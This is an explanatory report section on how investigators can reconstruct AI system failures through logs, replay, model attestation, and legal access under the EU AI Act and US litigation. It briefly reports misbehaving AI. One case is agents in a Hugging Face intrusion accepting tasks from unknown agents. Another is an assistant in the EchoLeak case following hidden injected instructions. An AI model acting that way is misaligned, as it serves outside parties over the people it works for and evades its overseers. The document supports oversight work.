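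When replay works, an investigator can take a rejected job application, change only the name, and score it again thousands of times. If the score changes consistently, the name influenced it, regardless of what is in the written reasoning. This experiment tests the system that made the decision, and it gives evidence of cause without anyone having to interpret the model's internals.

### What to save before it disappears

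Computer investigators have long started by collecting the evidence that disappears soonest. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a similar order for AI systems, with nine layers ranked from shortest-lived to longest-lived.

| Evidence | Prospects of recovering it |
|---|---|
| 1. Internal states in the processor's memory | Very poor; new work overwrites them within or between requests |
| 2. The full text given to the model | Usually lost with the request unless the system logged it |
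| 3. Traffic to and from tools, in transit | Possible only if capture was already running |
| 4. Working memory of the surrounding software | Possible in principle, with immature methods |
| 5. Logs of requests and responses | Usually good, if logging was on |
| 6. The documents the system searches | Good, but the contents keep changing |
| 7. Saved records of an agent's actions and memory | Good where the software keeps them |
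| 8. The model's parameters | Good for whoever holds them, usually the provider |
| 9. Training data and history | Most stable, but usually only the original developer has them |

The AI Act's logging duties apply mainly to the fifth layer. The evidence that best explains a failure is often in the last two layers, which the people first harmed can rarely access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate this with an invented case in which an AI assistant at a financial firm starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The provider examines the model and traces the behaviour, with high confidence, to corrupted training examples. The firm has logs and documents but not the model, and reaches a partial explanation. The regulator starts with little more than the outputs, then learns that the provider has already updated the model. The regulator can therefore show that the assistant behaved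 harmfully, but not why. Dehghantanha and Homayoun's procedure has not yet been tested on a body of real investigations.

Their main practical request is for "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped link between a piece of behaviour and the exact model version, settings, documents and serving conditions that produced it. A version name in a log isn't enough, because the investigator has to trust that the provider didn't change the model behind the name.

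A provider can easily compute a cryptographic hash of the file containing the model's parameters, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the file, and can publish the code without revealing the model. A matching hash proves that the file is unchanged, but not that the provider's servers used it to answer a particular request. Proving which file the servers used takes technical work that the AI Act does not yet specify.

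### What the recorders on Air India 171 left open

Defenders of AI logs can fairly reply that flight recorders don't record intentions either. On 12 June 2025, Air India flight 171, a Boeing 787, crashed just after take-off from Ahmedabad, killing 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground. The aircraft carried two recorders, each storing data and sound. India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau recovered about 49 hours of flight data and two hours of audio from one of them.

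According to the bureau's preliminary report, published that July, the switches that control fuel to the two engines moved from "run" to "cutoff" just after take-off, about one second apart. On the voice recording, one pilot asks the other why he cut off the fuel, and the other replies that he did not. About ten seconds after the first movement, the switches began to return to "run", too late to save the aircraft. The report did not identify which pilot said what, or determine whether anybody had moved the switches on purpose. It also mentioned a 2018 US advisory about a locking feature on similar switches that could be disengaged. Air India had not carried out the suggested inspections because they were not mandatory.

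The recorders were still valuable because they narrowed the inquiry to two switches and a few seconds. An AI log that did the same for a failed system would be worth having even if it didn't show why the model acted as it did. The investigators could narrow the inquiry that far because engineers know exactly what a fuel switch does and how an engine behaves without fuel. They could not tell from the data how the switches came to move. When an AI system fails, the part that nobody can fully explain is usually the system itself. But unlike the investigators of flight 171, who could not rerun the crew's actions, AI investigators can run the model again with a single detail changed, if the provider has kept it.

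## Records that are never made or cannot be shared

Investigators can reconstruct a failure only if a record exists and they may lawfully read it. Many AI models run on computers whose owners keep no log, and the logs that companies do keep contain many trade secrets and private conversations.

### A downloaded model has no recorder

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The download is essentially a large file of numbers, which cannot write to a disk or send data to its developer. Separate software loads the numbers, runs the calculations on the user's text and displays the answer, so any log comes from that software. Much of it is free and open to editing, so whoever runs it can switch off the logging, delete the log later or remove the logging code. By contrast, an airline that wanted to fly without a recorder would have to disable equipment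 that mechanics and inspectors check.

A hosted model runs on the provider's servers, so the provider can record every request. *Beyond Training* found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all have ways to link requests to customer accounts and trace them afterwards.

Such records have exposed serious misuse. In September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity by users of Claude Code, its programming agent. Over the next ten days it worked out the extent of the activity, closed accounts and warned targets. In November it announced that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used the agent against about 30 organisations and broken into a few. Anthropic could estimate that AI had done 80 to 90% of the work because the requests had gone through its servers. Some outside security researchers complained that the published account gave too little technical detail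 for them to check it.

In May 2024 US prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man with using Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone can download, to make thousands of sexual images of children. Instagram had tipped off the authorities after he allegedly sent some of the images to a teenager there. Investigators then found images and evidence of his prompts on his laptop. If he had shared nothing, the model's developer would have had no record to alert anyone.

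A company that runs an open-weight model locally has the parameters, the full input and all of the model's written reasoning. If it saves these, an investigator can replay a failure without the developer's help. With a hosted model, the developer may have retired the version or may refuse access. Local records can therefore be the most complete, although they are also the easiest for a company not to keep.

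Hardware could supply some of the missing assurance. Certain processors have a sealed area that can prove cryptographically which software ran inside it, and *Beyond Training* estimates that hosted AI services could offer such proofs within two or three years. But the owner of a downloaded model can run it on an ordinary processor.

### What the AI Act requires of open-weight models

The AI Act's logging duties fall on the provider and deployer of a system, whoever trained the model inside it. Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless somebody puts them on the market or into service as high-risk systems. An employer that downloads a model and builds its own tool for screening job applicants therefore becomes the provider of a high-risk system. From December 2027, Article 12 will require that tool to generate logs automatically, and the employer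 will normally have to keep them for at least six months.

Article 2(10) exempts individuals who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. Someone who runs a model on their own laptop to get help with a job application doesn't have to log anything. The exemption is reasonable, because without it the law could require people to keep records of their private activities. But it leaves personal use of local models unrecorded, the one setting where no provider can keep the records instead. Removing the exemption would do little about deliberate misuse, because criminals are unlikely to keep logs that the police could use against them.

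For businesses the problem is enforcement. An authority can fine an employer that has no logs, but the employer may run its tool for years before anybody asks for them. If the tool used a hosted model, the model's provider might have its own records. *Beyond Training* finds that commercial technology already exists for 15 of the 20 mechanisms it examines for overseeing models in use, but that this readiness depends on the deployer cooperating.

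### Trade secrets

Investigators from METR and Redwood Research studied the Hugging Face intrusion using transcripts that OpenAI attested were unredacted, but readers of the published report see much less. METR quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning in a private version for OpenAI. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property, so METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the internal research model, and part of the name that one agent had given itself.

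One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could explain why the agents accepted assignments from strangers on the message board. The investigators' agreed scope did not include testing that explanation, and outsiders cannot test it without knowing more about the training. METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The secrecy therefore mainly limits other people's ability to check the work.

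Deployers face a similar restriction every day, because some providers show them only a summary of a model's reasoning, or none of it. In a case like EchoLeak, the raw reasoning might show why the assistant followed the hidden instructions, but a summary can omit the relevant sentence. Deployers also can't run their own monitoring software on reasoning they never receive, although they are the ones who have to answer to their customers.

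When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in 2024, it said it hid the model's raw reasoning partly for competitive advantage, since rivals could use the text to train their own models. It also wanted to leave the reasoning unpolished for monitoring, and did not want to show unpolished text to users. OpenAI has since offered some customers the reasoning in encrypted form, which they can store and send back but cannot read. This could help investigators, because the deployer would hold the evidence and an authority could require OpenAI to decrypt it.

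In the EU, authorities can obtain a provider's records even if the provider claims they are trade secrets. Article 78 of the AI Act requires everyone involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code, and allows authorities to request only the data they strictly need. Within that limit, a provider must hand over the logs it controls in response to a reasoned request, and must give authorities access to its documentation and training data. Authorities can also obtain a high-risk system's source code if tests and documents have not shown whether the system complies. An authority investigating such a system would not have to accept a quota of thirty passages, though it could not freely publish what it read.

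These powers are weaker when a provider builds its tool on another company's model. If a hiring tool runs on a hosted OpenAI model, the tool's provider can hand over its own logs but not the model's raw reasoning, which it never received. The national authority may have to ask the AI Office for help, and the Act's original text gives the Office up to 30 days to respond. OpenAI normally deletes the content of requests from other companies' software after 30 days, so the evidence could disappear while the authority waits.

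The people affected have weaker rights. A customer in Austria was refused a phone contract after an automated credit check. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles behind the decision. But a company that says the explanation would reveal trade secrets must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

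### The fight over ChatGPT's logs

A cockpit voice recorder captures a few professionals who know it is running while they work. According to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025), 800 million people use ChatGPT each week, and the things they entrust to it include files, searches, passwords and other credentials.

EU data protection law allows a company to collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and to keep it in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires. An investigator would prefer to keep everything, because nobody knows in advance which entry will matter. Ryan Kriger, a University of Vermont lecturer, argued in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that a company that really cared about privacy wouldn't collect so much to begin with. The AI Act leaves some room for compromise,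 because Article 12 doesn't require full conversations. A hiring system's log could identify each applicant by a code and store the score and the system version.

A copyright case in New York has tested how far a court will go in the other direction. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had copied millions of its articles. Other news organisations joined later. ChatGPT's logs matter because they could show how often it reproduced articles for users.

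The first dispute was about keeping the logs. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations it would otherwise have deleted. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the company normally erases a chat within 30 days of the user deleting it. The order did not cover universities or businesses on OpenAI's Enterprise plan. OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended on 26 September 2025. It still holds some conversations from April to September 2025, but no longer has to keep any from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK.

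The second dispute was about handing logs over. OpenAI says the plaintiffs first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. They later sought a random sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI offered to search the sample and release only the relevant conversations, but the plaintiffs refused. In a December court filing, OpenAI (2025) argued that this much disclosure was disproportionate to the needs of the case. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reported that in January 2026 Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order to produce all 20 million. National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) describes the safeguards: a reduced sample, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order restricting use of the material.

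In March, Magistrate Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). She also found that the employee OpenAI chose to testify on its behalf was not properly prepared, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026).

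The plaintiffs say the safeguards and OpenAI's conduct ruined the evidence. In a July motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) alleged that OpenAI had deleted or compressed billions of conversations, replaced millions of those they requested, and redacted the sample so heavily that it was "unusable". They also alleged that OpenAI had misled the court for two years about its ability to search its own logs. OpenAI replied in August that the plaintiffs were trying to "rewrite history" and avoid proving their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026).

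Both sides asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a full trial, on 4 September. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that OpenAI counted 24 word-for-word reproductions in the 20 million logs. At that rate, the 1.4 billion conversations first requested would contain about 1,700, but this assumes the sample is representative, which the plaintiffs dispute. Rijo's (2026) *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* reports that, as of 2 November, the parties were still waiting for the ruling. No decision on the sanctions motion has been reported.

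Removing personal details from a log can destroy evidence. If investigators suspect that a hiring system marks down applicants with certain names, they cannot check this using a log without names. Replacing each name with a code would protect the applicants and preserve the evidence, provided that somebody kept the key and investigators could use it under supervision.

### Services that keep nothing

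The preservation order could not cover customers with a zero-data-retention agreement, because OpenAI never stores their requests or the model's answers. Other services delete content after a fixed period. The figures below come from OpenAI, *Beyond Training* and, for Anthropic's policy in 2025, Ezell and colleagues.

| Service or rule | Retention of content or logs |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, zero data retention | None |
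| OpenAI, standard service for other companies' software | 30 days |
| Anthropic, standard service | 30 days; up to two years for detected misuse |
| Google Vertex AI, abuse monitoring | 90 days; 60 days for some designated models |
| AI Act, logs of high-risk systems | At least six months |

A deployer of a high-risk system may use a zero-retention service, but it must keep the required logs itself. However, it cannot keep raw reasoning that the provider withholds. If the provider gives the deployer only a summary and deletes the reasoning as soon as the request ends, nobody will have the original if something goes wrong.

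Zero retention has good uses, such as protecting medical or legal records from theft. But a court can order disclosure only of data that exists, so each large disclosure order gives customers another reason to choose a service that stores nothing. OpenAI also says it is developing client-side encryption, which would make users' messages unreadable even to the company. Automated systems would still look for dangerous uses. Investigators could then need the user's cooperation to read a conversation on a hosted service, as they would with a local model.

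### What aviation's privacy rules could offer

Pilots had privacy concerns too, and US law addressed them by restricting how recordings can be used. The NTSB may not publish cockpit audio, and it may release only the parts of the written transcript that it considers relevant to the accident. Parties to a lawsuit cannot normally obtain the recording. A judge may allow access after listening to it in private, but only if a fair trial requires it and under an order that keeps the material within the case.

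A similar rule for AI logs would reassure users and give companies less reason to avoid keeping records. After an air crash, though, an official board examines the recording even if the victims' lawyers cannot. AI has no such board, so some of that examination happens through lawsuits like the one over ChatGPT's logs. If lawmakers adopted the secrecy rule without also creating an investigator, they could leave nobody with a right to examine the logs.

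Tiered access is more flexible. Ezell and colleagues propose putting redacted logs in incident reports and keeping the complete ones for investigators, with anonymous codes in place of users' names. They acknowledge that regulators may lack the expertise to analyse data that no one else is allowed to see. They suggest publishing part of the incident data or periodically reporting trends to oversight bodies, so that private findings lead to some accountability. Users would also need to trust the people with access. In Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, two ChatGPT users allege that outside companies already review millions of conversations without users' consent.

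Ezell and colleagues also propose limiting how long companies keep the data. Developers would store complete logs for a short default period and extend it when an incident needs investigation. They would keep logs longer from the start for agents in riskier settings, such as those with access to a user's shopping accounts. Similarly, a flight recorder overwrites its old data in normal use, but after an accident a US airline must keep the recording for at least 60 days, or longer if officials ask.

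This works when somebody notices the harm quickly. A 30-day retention period would have preserved records of the Hugging Face intrusion, which OpenAI traced to its agents about a week after it ended, but not of the first warning signs, which staff had noticed around 26 May, 55 days before the discovery. It would also be too short to detect the hiring disparity that takes 17 months of data to find. A running tally for each group would show that disparity while revealing far less about any individual, though finding the cause would still require some of the original applications.

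All these safeguards can work for a business that runs a local model, because an authority can identify the business, inspect its records and order it to preserve them. They fail for a private individual who keeps no log, because secrecy rules, tiered access and orders to extend retention all depend on a record existing. Investigators must then rely on traces elsewhere, such as in the victim's systems, on the platform that carried the output or on a seized computer.

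Aviation rules leave a similar gap, since most small private aircraft don't have to carry flight recorders. Investigators rely on wreckage, radar tracks and navigation devices when these aircraft crash. But a light aircraft can do only limited damage, and it leaves wreckage at the crash site. Someone with a downloaded model can harm people in several countries from home, and the victims may never learn that a model was involved.
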